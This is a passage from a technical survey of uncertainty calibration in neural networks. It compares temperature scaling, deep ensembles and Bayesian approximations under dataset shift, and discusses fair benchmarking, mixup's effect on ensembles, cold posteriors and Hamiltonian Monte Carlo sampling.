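The methods ranked quite differently on MNIST. As the digits rotated or moved across the frame, accuracy fell by similar amounts for all methods, but the Brier scores diverged. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on unshifted digits but the best Brier score under strong shift, better even than the ensemble's. It was the least confident method overall, and its few confident predictions were more often right. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every method except the plain network.

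This result did not carry over to larger problems. On CIFAR-10, variational inference had a median Brier score of 0.363, better than temperature scaling but much worse than the ensemble. It also performed poorly on the advertising data and was difficult to apply to the LSTM. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to rankings on other datasets, which is a reason to be cautious about the many Bayesian methods tested mainly on small problems.

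On the text data, the networks learned ten of the 20 News topics and then received articles on the other ten. These articles are out-of-distribution by Ovadia and colleagues' own definition, because none of the known labels is correct for them, although the paper calls them shifted. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about them than about articles on familiar topics. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase uncertainty, and both last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network. The ranking was similar in a test with bacterial DNA, where the networks had learned ten classes of bacteria and also received sequences from 60 others. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

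Ensembles did not always do best on unfamiliar inputs. When the CIFAR-10 networks received images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy. However, a method could score well on entropy by being uncertain about everything, so a fairer test is how often a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. In the 2020 recalculation, this happened 96.5% of the time for the plain network, 96.7% with temperature scaling and 95.8% for the ensemble. Temperature scaling made almost no difference because it raises the uncertainty of familiar and unfamiliar images alike.

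The advertising task was to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement, which happened in about a quarter of the 37 million records. To simulate shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categorical entries in each record with random ones. This imitates how categories appear and disappear over time in practice. The table gives medians across the levels of replacement and includes a constant forecast of 25% for comparison.

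| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.385 | 0.788 | 9.7% |
| Temperature | 0.391 | 0.829 | 11.3% |
| Dropout | 0.373 | 0.577 | 8.5% |
| Ensemble | 0.366 | 0.552 | 10.0% |
| Always 25% | 0.375 | 0.562 | about 0% |

Temperature scaling made the plain network worse on all three measures, probably because the fitted temperature was below 1. The networks trained for only one pass through the data and may have been underconfident before the shift. In that case, scaling would have raised their confidence before the shift made them overconfident. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels, but dropout overtook it once more than 60% of the entries were random. Neither result is impressive, because the ensemble's median scores are only slightly better than those of the constant forecast, and the plain network's are worse.

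### Why a fixed temperature fails

Suppose a developer fits T so that average confidence and accuracy are both 90% on the validation images. Corruption then lowers accuracy to 60%, but average confidence falls only to 80%. The ECE is at least 0.20, because the average size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the bins can't be smaller than the overall gap. The developer has no labels from the corrupted images with which to refit T.

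A higher T would correct the overconfidence on corrupted images but make the model underconfident on clean ones, so no single T suits both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are two classes and the model is equally confident on every image of the same kind. Lowering the confidence on corrupted images from 80% to 60% means reducing the difference between the logits from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to 0.41, which requires a temperature 3.4 times as high. On clean images, that temperature would lower the confidence from 90% to 66%, although the accuracy is still 90%.

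An ensemble can lower its confidence without new labels if its members disagree. Suppose five members each give their preferred class 80% on a corrupted image. If all five agree, the average is 80%. If they split three to two, the leading class gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. If they split this way on half of the corrupted images and agreed on the rest, average confidence would be 68%, much closer to the accuracy. On clean images the members would rarely disagree, so their confidence would hardly change. But they may not disagree often enough on corrupted ones.

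Later tests have confirmed that a fixed temperature calibrates unpredictably under dataset shift. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that calibration error after temperature scaling was 2.0% on ordinary ImageNet images and ranged from 1.8% to 42.5% on six shifted test sets, so some shifts are evidently harmless. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that corrections fitted on clean data improved the calibration of newer image networks at the two lowest corruption strengths but could worsen it at high strengths.

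Whether temperature scaling helps here also depends on the metric. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added artificial cloud to satellite images and found that at medium strength, temperature scaling left one model's ECE almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without it. Under heavier cloud it increased the ECE, but it still improved the NLL at the highest strength. Temperature scaling can therefore reduce the penalty for extreme mistakes while leaving confidence further from accuracy on average.

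### Fitting the temperature on damaged images

If nobody has labels from the new data, a repair must make up for them with an assumption about the shift. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, damage the validation images before fitting the temperature. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels, from the network's normal accuracy down to random guessing.
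2. For each level, find the amount of random pixel noise that lowers the network's accuracy to it.
3. Combine the ten noisy copies of the validation set, keeping the original labels.
4. Fit the temperature on the combined set.

The new temperature was tested on shifts that had not been used to fit it, such as rotation and blur. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, the average ECE fell from 15.8% with an ordinary temperature to 5.3% with the new one. The new temperature was better for nine of the 11 networks. On ImageNet, it made no real difference for a ResNet-50 (5.0% against 4.9%) and raised the average ECE of a VGG19 from 4.5% to 9.3%.

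On clean images, the ImageNet networks were about as badly calibrated with the new temperature as with no correction, the same trade-off as in the two-class example. This is partly hidden in the reported averages because Tomani and colleagues pooled test images from all ten strengths before calculating the ECE, so underconfidence on mild shifts could cancel overconfidence on severe ones.

They preferred isotonic regression fitted on the same noisy images, because it stayed well calibrated on clean images too. However, it gave a worse NLL under shift than an ordinary temperature did for 10 of the 11 networks. On ImageNet, for example, the ResNet-50 had an NLL of 2.93 with isotonic regression and 2.65 with the ordinary temperature.

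Both versions assume that future shifts will affect confidence and accuracy in roughly the same way as pixel noise, with mild and severe cases in similar proportions. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) makes a similar assumption, using another image corruption to stand in for the unknown shift. It reports a lower ECE than the other methods it compared at every corruption strength, but the more elaborate of its two versions still had an ECE of 10.7% on sketches of ImageNet objects.

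### Learning from several sources

A developer with labelled data from several sources, called domains, can learn how the best temperature varies. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fit a separate temperature for each domain, then fit a linear regression that predicts the domain's temperature from the network's features for each validation image. The regression then predicts a temperature for each new image from its features, so nobody needs to know which domain the image comes from.

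The table gives the average ECE, in percent, of a ResNet-50 on domains left out of the fitting. The single temperature is fitted to the pooled data from all the known domains. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experiments, and GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks, divided by contributor.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Temperature for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
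| Corrupted ImageNet | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| RxRx1 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| GLDv2 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The result on cell images is the most persuasive because that test used new experiments. The ImageNet test was easier because Yu and colleagues fitted their method on clean images and on corruptions of strengths 1 and 5, then tested it on strengths 2 to 4, which lie between them. The test therefore did not show how the method would perform on corruptions stronger than any in the fitting data.

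Their theory makes the underlying assumption explicit. Let the error on a domain be the average distance between the confidences a method gives and those of the best correction for that domain. Apart from a term that shrinks with more data, they prove that

error on new domain ≤ weighted error on known domains + ½ × distance + λ

The distance measures how far the new inputs are from the closest suitable mixture of the known domains. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that a single correction could have on that mixture and the new domain. Good calibration on 20 hospitals therefore helps at a 21st only if the new hospital's scans resemble some mixture of the others' scans and one correction works for all of them. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to require several labelled domains that also represent the future shift.

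### Unlabelled and unrelated inputs

Sometimes a developer has inputs from the new source but no labels. Importance weighting then gives each validation example a weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

and fits the temperature to the weighted NLL. If dark photographs have become twice as common, each dark validation photograph counts twice. As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, this is valid only if the same input still has the same chance of each label, and if the old data cover every kind of input in the new data. A validation set with no foggy photographs cannot reveal how accurate the network is in fog, whatever the weights. A change in how common the classes are, such as a disease becoming more frequent, requires a different procedure.

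*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* also tested CPCS and TransCal, two methods that use unlabelled inputs from the new source. The methods improved calibration under stronger corruption for the paper's ImageNet network but not for its CIFAR-10 network. The corruptions may well have violated the coverage condition.

A more recent idea is to include images unrelated to the task when fitting the temperature. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) uses such images to fit a rule that gives each input its own temperature, based on the overall size of its logits. Roschewitz and colleagues found that an ordinary single temperature did at least as well when it was also fitted with unrelated images. They added photographs of textures, equal to about 10% of the validation set, to the fitting data for all eight tasks,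 including mammograms and chest X-rays.

This improved calibration under shift for single networks but sometimes made it considerably worse on unshifted data. Presumably the textures raise the temperature because they have no correct label. If so, the method assumes that future shift will require lowering confidence by about as much as the textures do. With ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse even on shifted data, perhaps because disagreement among the members had already lowered the confidence.

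Changing how a network is trained can make a shift-specific correction unnecessary, though it still assumes that what the network learns will hold after the shift. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, combining label smoothing with a reward for high entropy gave the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, often with somewhat worse results on unshifted data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) also modifies training without using data from the new source. On unshifted CIFAR-100 images, a ResNet-50 trained with its method had an ECE of 2.84%, compared with 17.11% for ordinary training. After temperature scaling, however, ordinary training had a slightly lower ECE, at 2.31% against 2.49%.

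Collecting a few labels from the new source requires the much weaker assumption that the data will not change again soon. In the example with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, labelling 200 images would give an estimate of the accuracy to within about seven percentage points, easily enough to reveal the 20-point gap and choose a better temperature.

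## Comparing and combining the two methods on equal terms

A developer can use temperature scaling and ensembles together, although the 2019 benchmark makes them look like alternatives. The benchmark fitted a temperature for the plain network but not for dropout, variational inference or the ensemble. To apply temperature scaling to an ensemble, a developer can use the logarithms of its averaged probabilities as logits, because the softmax of log p is p. Log p is then divided by T, just as a single network's logits would be.

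In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that a comparison is fair only if every method gets its own temperature. They then measure how many independently trained networks a deep ensemble needs to match each rival method.

### A temperature for every method

Suppose that, on the same two-class task, classifier A is right 90% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to every prediction, while classifier B is right 85% of the time and assigns 85% confidence to every prediction.

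| | Accuracy | Confidence | NLL | NLL with fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 99% | 0.470 | 0.325 |
| Classifier B | 85% | 85% | 0.423 | 0.423 |

B has a lower raw NLL, although A is more accurate. A temperature of 2.1 lowers A's confidence to 90%, which brings its NLL well below B's. The raw comparison therefore penalises A for overconfidence that is very easy to correct.

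Ashukha and colleagues therefore propose the calibrated log-likelihood:

CLL = (1/n) Σ_i log q_i(T\*)

Here q_i(T) is the probability of the true label of example i after scaling by T, and T\* is the temperature that gives the highest log-likelihood on held-out examples. The figures below are calibrated NLLs, which are CLLs with the opposite sign, so lower is still better.

The CIFAR datasets have no validation set, and taking one from the training images would make the networks worse than published ones. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set at random into two halves, fitted the temperature on each half and evaluated on the other. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

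The correction changed the rankings. On two ResNets and a wide ResNet, a single ordinary network now matched dropout, variational inference and another Bayesian approximation (the Laplace method) in most cases. Much of the apparent benefit of these methods had come from a better temperature. On CIFAR-10, a single wide ResNet had a calibrated NLL of 0.125. Ten samples gave 0.119 with dropout and 0.127 with variational inference, while a deep ensemble of ten networks reached 0.095. The correction also helped ensembles, which moved up to first place on CIFAR-100 for two of the four network designs.

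A similar objection applies to plots of accuracy above a confidence threshold, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used in their test with digits and letters. Methods with different temperatures keep different numbers of predictions above a threshold of 90%, so their accuracies are calculated on different shares of the inputs. Ashukha and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy after each method has rejected the same share.

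The calibrated log-likelihood's correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, so it adds little information about uncertainty beyond what accuracy provides. It also requires the developer to have labels from the same source as the test data. Under dataset shift, the best temperature is unknown, so a method that needs less correction has an advantage that this score does not measure.

### How many networks a method is worth

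A difference of 0.01 in NLL means little to most readers. Ashukha and colleagues translate such differences into the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE), the size of the deep ensemble that performs as well as the method in question. For a method m that averages k predictions,

DEE_m(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL_ensemble(l) ≥ CLL_m(k)

with straight-line interpolation between whole numbers of networks. Each of the k predictions takes one pass through a network, so the score compares methods by what they achieve for a given cost of prediction.

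Building this scale took a lot of training. The group trained 128 networks for each of eight combinations of a network design with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and 50 networks on ImageNet. Besides dropout and variational inference, the tests included three methods that collect several sets of weights from one training run:

- **SWAG** keeps training a finished network at a constant step size, fits a bell curve to the weights it passes through, and draws new networks from that curve.
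- **Snapshot ensembles** repeatedly raise the step size and lower it again to almost zero, saving the weights at the end of each cycle.
- **Cyclical SGLD** (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) uses similar cycles, but adds random noise to the updates so that the saved weights approximate samples from the posterior. It saves three sets of weights per cycle.

| Method | DEE on CIFAR with 100 samples | DEE on ImageNet with 50 samples |
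|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1.1 to 1.5 | – |
| Variational inference | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 |
| SWAG | 2.0 to 6.0 | – |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.1 to 28.2 | – |
| Snapshot ensemble | 6.2 to 100 | 4.2 |

A hundred passes through a dropout network performed worse than two independent networks. The dropout scores barely changed between ten samples and a hundred. The ranking fits the earlier finding by Fort and colleagues, since dropout, variational inference and SWAG stay near one solution while the two cyclical methods move between several.

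Among high scores, a large difference in DEE can mean only a small difference in calibrated NLL, because adding networks helps less as an ensemble grows. On ImageNet, a deep ensemble's calibrated NLL was 0.935 with one network, 0.823 with five, 0.805 with ten and 0.788 with 50, so a DEE of 10 and a DEE of 50 differ by only 0.017 in NLL. The snapshot ensemble had a DEE of only 4.2 despite using 50 snapshots, but its NLL of 0.830 represents about 71% of the improvement that 50 independent networks achieved over one.

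The score also depends on how well the independent networks were trained. For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots matched 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that those networks needed longer training or a different schedule. In other cases, the methods compared with independent networks may have been at a disadvantage, because the group mostly reused published settings instead of tuning each method for each number of samples.

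Finally, DEE does not count training compute, where deep ensembles are weakest. On CIFAR, each snapshot took 40 epochs and each independent network took 300 or 400. A hundred snapshots therefore took as much training as ten VGG16 networks (an older image design) or 13 ResNets. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the snapshots performed as well as 34 independent networks, so they clearly saved training. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, they matched only six, so it would have been better to spend the same epochs training independent networks. On average, the methods that save weights during training matched deep ensembles on CIFAR with two to five times less training, but they could need up to 25 times as much compute for each prediction.

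### Test-time augmentation

During training, developers usually alter images at random, such as by flipping them or enlarging a part. Test-time augmentation does the same to a new image and averages the predictions for the altered copies. In an ensemble, each member can process its own random copy, so the number of passes stays the same. The table shows how test-time augmentation affected the calibrated NLL of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A single network without augmentation scored 0.938.

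| Passes | Ensemble | Ensemble with augmentation | Single network with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.851 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.805 |

Averaging one network's predictions over 50 randomly augmented copies of each image worked as well as averaging ten independent networks, each run once on the unaltered image. Variational inference with 50 augmented samples scored 0.805, the same as augmentation alone. Anyone who proposes a new way to average predictions from one network should therefore compare it with test-time augmentation.

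Augmentation worsened the score of an ensemble of five, the size most developers would use, although Ashukha and colleagues say that it improves ensembles "for free". Presumably, five random crops were too few to make up for what each one cut off. On the small CIFAR images, augmentation made little difference to deep ensembles and sometimes harmed them slightly.

The ImageNet results also show that the choice of score matters. Without a fitted temperature, augmentation worsened the deep ensembles' log-likelihood even though it improved their accuracy. The cause was the severe random cropping standard for ImageNet, and milder crops avoided the problem. But with a fitted temperature, severe crops can give a better result than milder ones, and comparing raw scores would not have revealed this.

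### Why calibrated members can form an underconfident average

Averaging members' predictions fails to produce calibrated probabilities even in a simple case. Suppose two ensemble members predict which of two equally common classes an input belongs to. Each member uses its own signal, which is right 80% of the time independently of the other signal, and assigns 80% probability to the class its signal indicates. Each member is then perfectly calibrated.

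If both signals point to class A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. Each signal favours A by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1, and the true probability of A is 16/17, or about 0.94. The average of the two members' predictions is still 0.80. If the signals disagree, they cancel out, and both the true probability and the average are 0.50.

| Signals | Share of cases | Average | True probability | Average with T = 0.5 |
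|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 68% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Disagree | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ensemble is underconfident by 14 percentage points in 68% of cases, which gives an ECE of about 0.096. A temperature of 0.5 corrects this exactly, because it doubles the difference between the logits from log 4 to log 16 in those cases and leaves a difference of zero unchanged. The NLL is 0.500 for one member, 0.429 for the average, and 0.374 for the average after temperature scaling.

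With more members, a single temperature is usually only approximately right. If three such members all agree, their average probability is 0.80 and the correct probability is 64/65, which requires a temperature of 0.33. If two agree and one does not, the average is 0.60 and the correct probability is 0.80, which requires a temperature of 0.29.

The members of a real ensemble do not use independent signals, since they receive the same image and were trained on the same data. If both members used the same signal, they would always agree, the correct probability would be 0.80, and the average would need no correction. The right temperature therefore depends on how much the members' errors overlap, so a developer has to fit it on labelled data.

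In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales (2021) give a more general argument. An ensemble's confidence is the average probability its members assign to the class the ensemble predicts. Each member's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own top class, which is at least as high as the probability it assigns to the ensemble's class. The ensemble therefore can't be more confident than its members are on average. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must be underconfident overall.

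The argument shows that an ensemble can't have calibrated members, a calibrated average and a gain in accuracy all at once. Wu and Gales say that only the final prediction needs to be calibrated. Because some predictions need a larger correction than others, they also tried separate temperatures for different ranges of confidence, and report that this worked well on CIFAR-100 with few extra parameters.

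### Averaging first and calibrating afterwards

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, tested the order of the two steps. They used a ResNet and the full CIFAR-100 training set in this comparison:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Single networks, each with a temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
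| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Average of corrected networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members before averaging them gave the worst ECE, as expected from Wu and Gales's argument. The calibrated members' accuracy and confidence were both about 71%. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 78% but could not raise confidence, and disagreement among the members lowered it.

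In the table, temperature scaling alone lowered the NLL by 0.10, averaging alone lowered it by 0.39, and averaging followed by temperature scaling lowered it by 0.40. Nearly all of the combined gain in NLL therefore came from the ensemble, and the temperature mainly improved the ECE. Ranking by ECE alone would put a single network with a temperature (2.1%) above the best ensemble (3.4%), even though the single network's predictions were much worse.

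Rahaman and Thiery were mainly interested in small datasets. They trained ensembles of 30 networks on as few as 950 CIFAR-10 images, with 50 more for fitting the temperature, and repeated the fit with 50 different validation sets. They compared four procedures:

1. Average the members and make no correction.
2. Give each member its own temperature, then average.
3. Apply one common temperature to all members, chosen so that their average fits the validation labels best.
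4. Average the members, then fit a temperature to the result.

Procedures 3 and 4 did about equally well, and both did better than the other two on most measures and datasets, including scans for diabetic eye disease. Procedure 3 makes the members slightly overconfident so that their average is calibrated. It would also work in the two-signal example, where a temperature of 0.5 raises each member's confidence to 0.94. Rahaman and Thiery prefer procedure 4 because it is simpler. More flexible corrections such as vector and matrix scaling gave no significant advantage and overfitted the tiny validation sets.

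In all their experiments, the best temperature was below 1, so it raised the ensemble's confidence. This may be risky under dataset shift, where lower confidence helps protect an ensemble. In their one test on corrupted images, an ensemble trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images had an ECE of 15.1% on images with Gaussian noise, and the temperature reduced it to 1.7%. But this ensemble was very underconfident before scaling. The ensembles in the 2019 benchmark were overconfident under strong corruption, so a temperature below 1 would have made their calibration worse.

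The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. Rahaman and Thiery report that fitting a temperature widened the gap in median entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images from 0.359 to 0.521. But a temperature changes the whole scale of the entropies, so a wider gap need not mean better separation. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, instead measured how often an ensemble trained on ImageNet gave a random unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Fitting a temperature lowered this share slightly, from 92.1% to 91.2% for images very different from the familiar ones and from 78.8% to 78.0% for similar ones.

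### Training methods that already lower confidence

If members start out overconfident, the caution that averaging adds is useful. Some popular training methods remove the overconfidence beforehand, and averaging then goes too far. Mixup is one of these. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with those proportions, so the network learns to give less extreme probabilities.

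Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, trained wide ResNets with and without mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested deep ensembles of four networks, MC dropout with 20 samples, and BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights. Over five repetitions, mixup improved the accuracy of all three and worsened their calibration. Individual mixup networks were underconfident, and their ensembles were more so. Label smoothing had the same effect, particularly when it moved at least 20% of the label's probability to the other classes.

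Rahaman and Thiery saw a similar pattern when they averaged 20 predictions from networks trained with mixup on the full datasets. With MC dropout on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 4.9% for single predictions to 9.1% for their average.

Wen and colleagues proposed applying mixup selectively. After each epoch, their method compares accuracy and confidence for every class on validation images, then uses mixup in the next epoch only for classes where the network is not underconfident. On CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs in over 80% of epochs, but to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. With BatchEnsemble, the method cut the ECE to less than a fifth of that with ordinary mixup, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points across the ensembles tested.

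The problem was much smaller on ImageNet, where ordinary mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE from 2.0% to 2.1% and the selective version lowered it to 1.5%.

Fitting a temperature after averaging is a simpler remedy. When Rahaman and Thiery did this with ensembles trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding mixup improved the results. Mixup can therefore be used with ensembles, but it makes their uncorrected probabilities unreliable. Other kinds of augmentation may not cause this problem. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports better calibration and accuracy from giving each member a different kind of augmentation and mixing in some unaltered images.

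### Shared code for fair comparisons

Few researchers can train a thousand networks to check one new method, and those who write their own baselines may tune them badly. Shared code reduces both problems. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of benchmarks for uncertainty and robustness that runs on TensorFlow. Its authors include Lakshminarayanan and Gal, so the project had experts on deep ensembles and on MC dropout.

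Torch-Uncertainty is a newer library for PyTorch, an alternative to TensorFlow. It includes temperature scaling, deep ensembles and many Bayesian methods, and lets users combine them. Lafage and colleagues used it to train three vision transformers, a newer design than the ResNet, first on 13 million images and then on ImageNet. They chose the step size for the second stage from four values. They used 1% of ImageNet's official validation images to monitor training and kept the other 99% for testing.

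| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Single network with temperature | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble of three | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble of three with temperature | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The single network was already well calibrated, so temperature scaling did not improve it. Averaging improved accuracy and NLL but tripled the ECE, and fitting a temperature afterwards removed the increase. Test-time augmentation, which had worked well for a ResNet-50, cut the transformer's accuracy from 80.7% to 75.1% and raised its ECE to 0.24. (The paper labels the ECE figures as percentages, but they appear to be fractions.) The benefit of augmentation evidently depends on the network or on the kind of augmentation.

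Lafage and colleagues' second task was to label every pixel in synthetic street scenes. They trained all methods with the same hyperparameters, including the step size and the number of epochs (100). The deep ensemble had the best NLL, at 0.17 compared with 0.18 for a single network, but its ECE was higher, at 1.58% compared with 0.51%. They attribute the higher ECE to augmentation during training.

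Using the same settings for every method does not guarantee that all are equally well tuned, because a step size that suits one may make another perform worse. The library saves the best version of a network for each validation metric, because the epoch with the best accuracy is often not the one with the best calibration. This is useful to a developer who cares about one metric, but a paper that took each score from a different epoch would report a combination of scores that no single version of the network achieved. Lafage and colleagues publish their settings and the weights of their transformers, so a researcher who suspects that a baseline was poorly tuned can retrain it to check.

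## Ensembles against near-exact Bayesian inference

Equal tuning and shared code make comparisons fairer, but they don't explain why Bayesian networks so often lost to ensembles. Variational inference and MC dropout only roughly approximate the posterior, so their poor results could mean either that averaging over the posterior is wrong for neural networks or that the approximations were too far from it. Finding out required samples from much closer to the true posterior. The first large study to try this concluded that the posterior itself predicts badly. A more exact study a year later found that averaging over the posterior beat a deep ensemble on ordinary test images but lost by a wide margin on corrupted ones.

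### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled networks with a method that resembles ordinary training with a controlled amount of noise added to each update. They also varied how sharply the distribution favours the best-fitting weights, using a posterior temperature τ:

p_τ(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/τ)

This temperature acts on the distribution over weights and is unrelated to the T of temperature scaling, which acts on a finished model's logits. At τ = 1 the formula gives the true posterior, and below 1 it gives a "cold" posterior. Suppose two weight settings have posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. At τ = 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and at τ = 0.1 they are about a million to one. Sampling at τ = 0.1 is like counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior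 to match. As τ approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain, which are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution that ordinary training with weight decay tries to find.

In Bayesian theory, τ should be 1, but predictions in the experiments were better at much lower values. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL were clearly better below τ = 0.1. Even at τ = 0.0001, the averaged networks did better than both the true posterior (τ = 1) and a single ordinary network. For a network classifying IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. In both tasks, averaging over the true posterior gave worse predictions than training one network in the usual way.

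Earlier researchers had often used cold posteriors without drawing attention to them. Wenzel and colleagues list four sampling papers with temperatures of 0.2 or lower, two of which had introduced the sharpening by accident. Papers on variational inference had done something similar by weakening the term that pulls the approximation towards the prior. Ashukha and colleagues, for instance, multiplied that term by a factor between 0.00001 and 0.001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that predicted well at τ = 1.

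They looked for the cause in the sampling, the prior and the likelihood. To check the sampling, they compared their method with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial data for which τ = 1 had to be best, and the two agreed closely. But those networks had only ten units per layer, so the check is weak evidence about a ResNet. The prior seemed a more likely cause. When they drew random ResNets from it, each one assigned most images to only a few classes, which is an implausible assumption about CIFAR-10. Yet changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and they left the cause open.

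### Data augmentation and label noise

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, traced much of the effect to data augmentation. They ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without random flips and crops, and with two ways of normalising the network's internal values.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, τ = 1 | Accuracy, τ = 0.1 | NLL, τ = 1 | NLL, τ = 0.1 |
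|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | **91.12%** | 0.376 | **0.282** |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | **89.63%** | 0.434 | **0.317** |
| Batch | No | **86.93%** | 85.20% | **0.401** | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | **84.27%** | 80.84% | **0.471** | 0.574 |

The cold posterior performed better than the true posterior with data augmentation but worse without it, regardless of the normalisation used. A plausible reason is that the likelihood counts each photograph once, although the network trains on many altered versions of it. Sharpening the posterior would then make up for the evidence that the likelihood leaves out.

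The table also shows that a strictly Bayesian analysis gives up accuracy. The best result without augmentation, 86.93%, is four points below the cold posterior with augmentation. A developer who wants accurate predictions would keep the augmentation and accept the sharpened posterior.

Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, because that experiment used none. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code at τ = 1 and got an accuracy of 85.5%, well above the published 81%. When they sampled more exactly, τ = 1 also gave the best accuracy and NLL. Inaccurate sampling is therefore a more likely cause than the posterior on that task.

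Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, defend cold posteriors on different grounds, arguing that common priors imply far more label noise than CIFAR-10 contains. If people almost always agree that a photograph shows a frog, asking a second person adds little information. Under a prior that implies noisy labels, a single label counts as weak evidence, and the model remains too uncertain after training on it. Lowering τ gives the label more weight, which may bring the model closer to its designer's beliefs.

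Adlam and colleagues show that in Gaussian process regression, a simpler Bayesian model, every temperature corresponds to the true posterior under some other prior. They find no such exact equivalence for classification. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) also defend tempering in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. Wenzel and colleagues reject one of Wilson and Izmailov's arguments, that a simple change of likelihood turns a cold posterior into an ordinary one, as wrong.

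### Sampling with 512 processors

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

Low ground corresponds to probable weights. Each new sample takes four steps:

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, using the slope of U over the whole training set to update its speed.
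3. Compare the total energy, height plus energy of motion, at the start and the end. Exact motion would conserve it, so any change comes from the finite step size.
4. Move to the new weights with probability min(1, exp(energy at start − energy at end)), and otherwise stay at the old ones.

The last step corrects for errors in the simulation, so a long enough run samples from the true posterior. Samplers that use less compute skip this correction and estimate the slope from small batches of data.

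The method takes an enormous amount of computation for a neural network. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a path length of πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. For CIFAR-10 they used α² = 0.2 and a step size of 0.00001, which gives about 70,000 steps per sample, each requiring a full pass through the training data. They ran three separate chains (sequences of samples), discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The whole run took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of training. The deep ensemble in the comparison had 50 networks trained for 500 epochs each, or 25,000 epochs in total.

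To make this feasible, they divided the data among 512 of Google's tensor processing units, but one CIFAR sample still took roughly an hour. They present HMC as a tool for studying the posterior and call it impractical for most applications.

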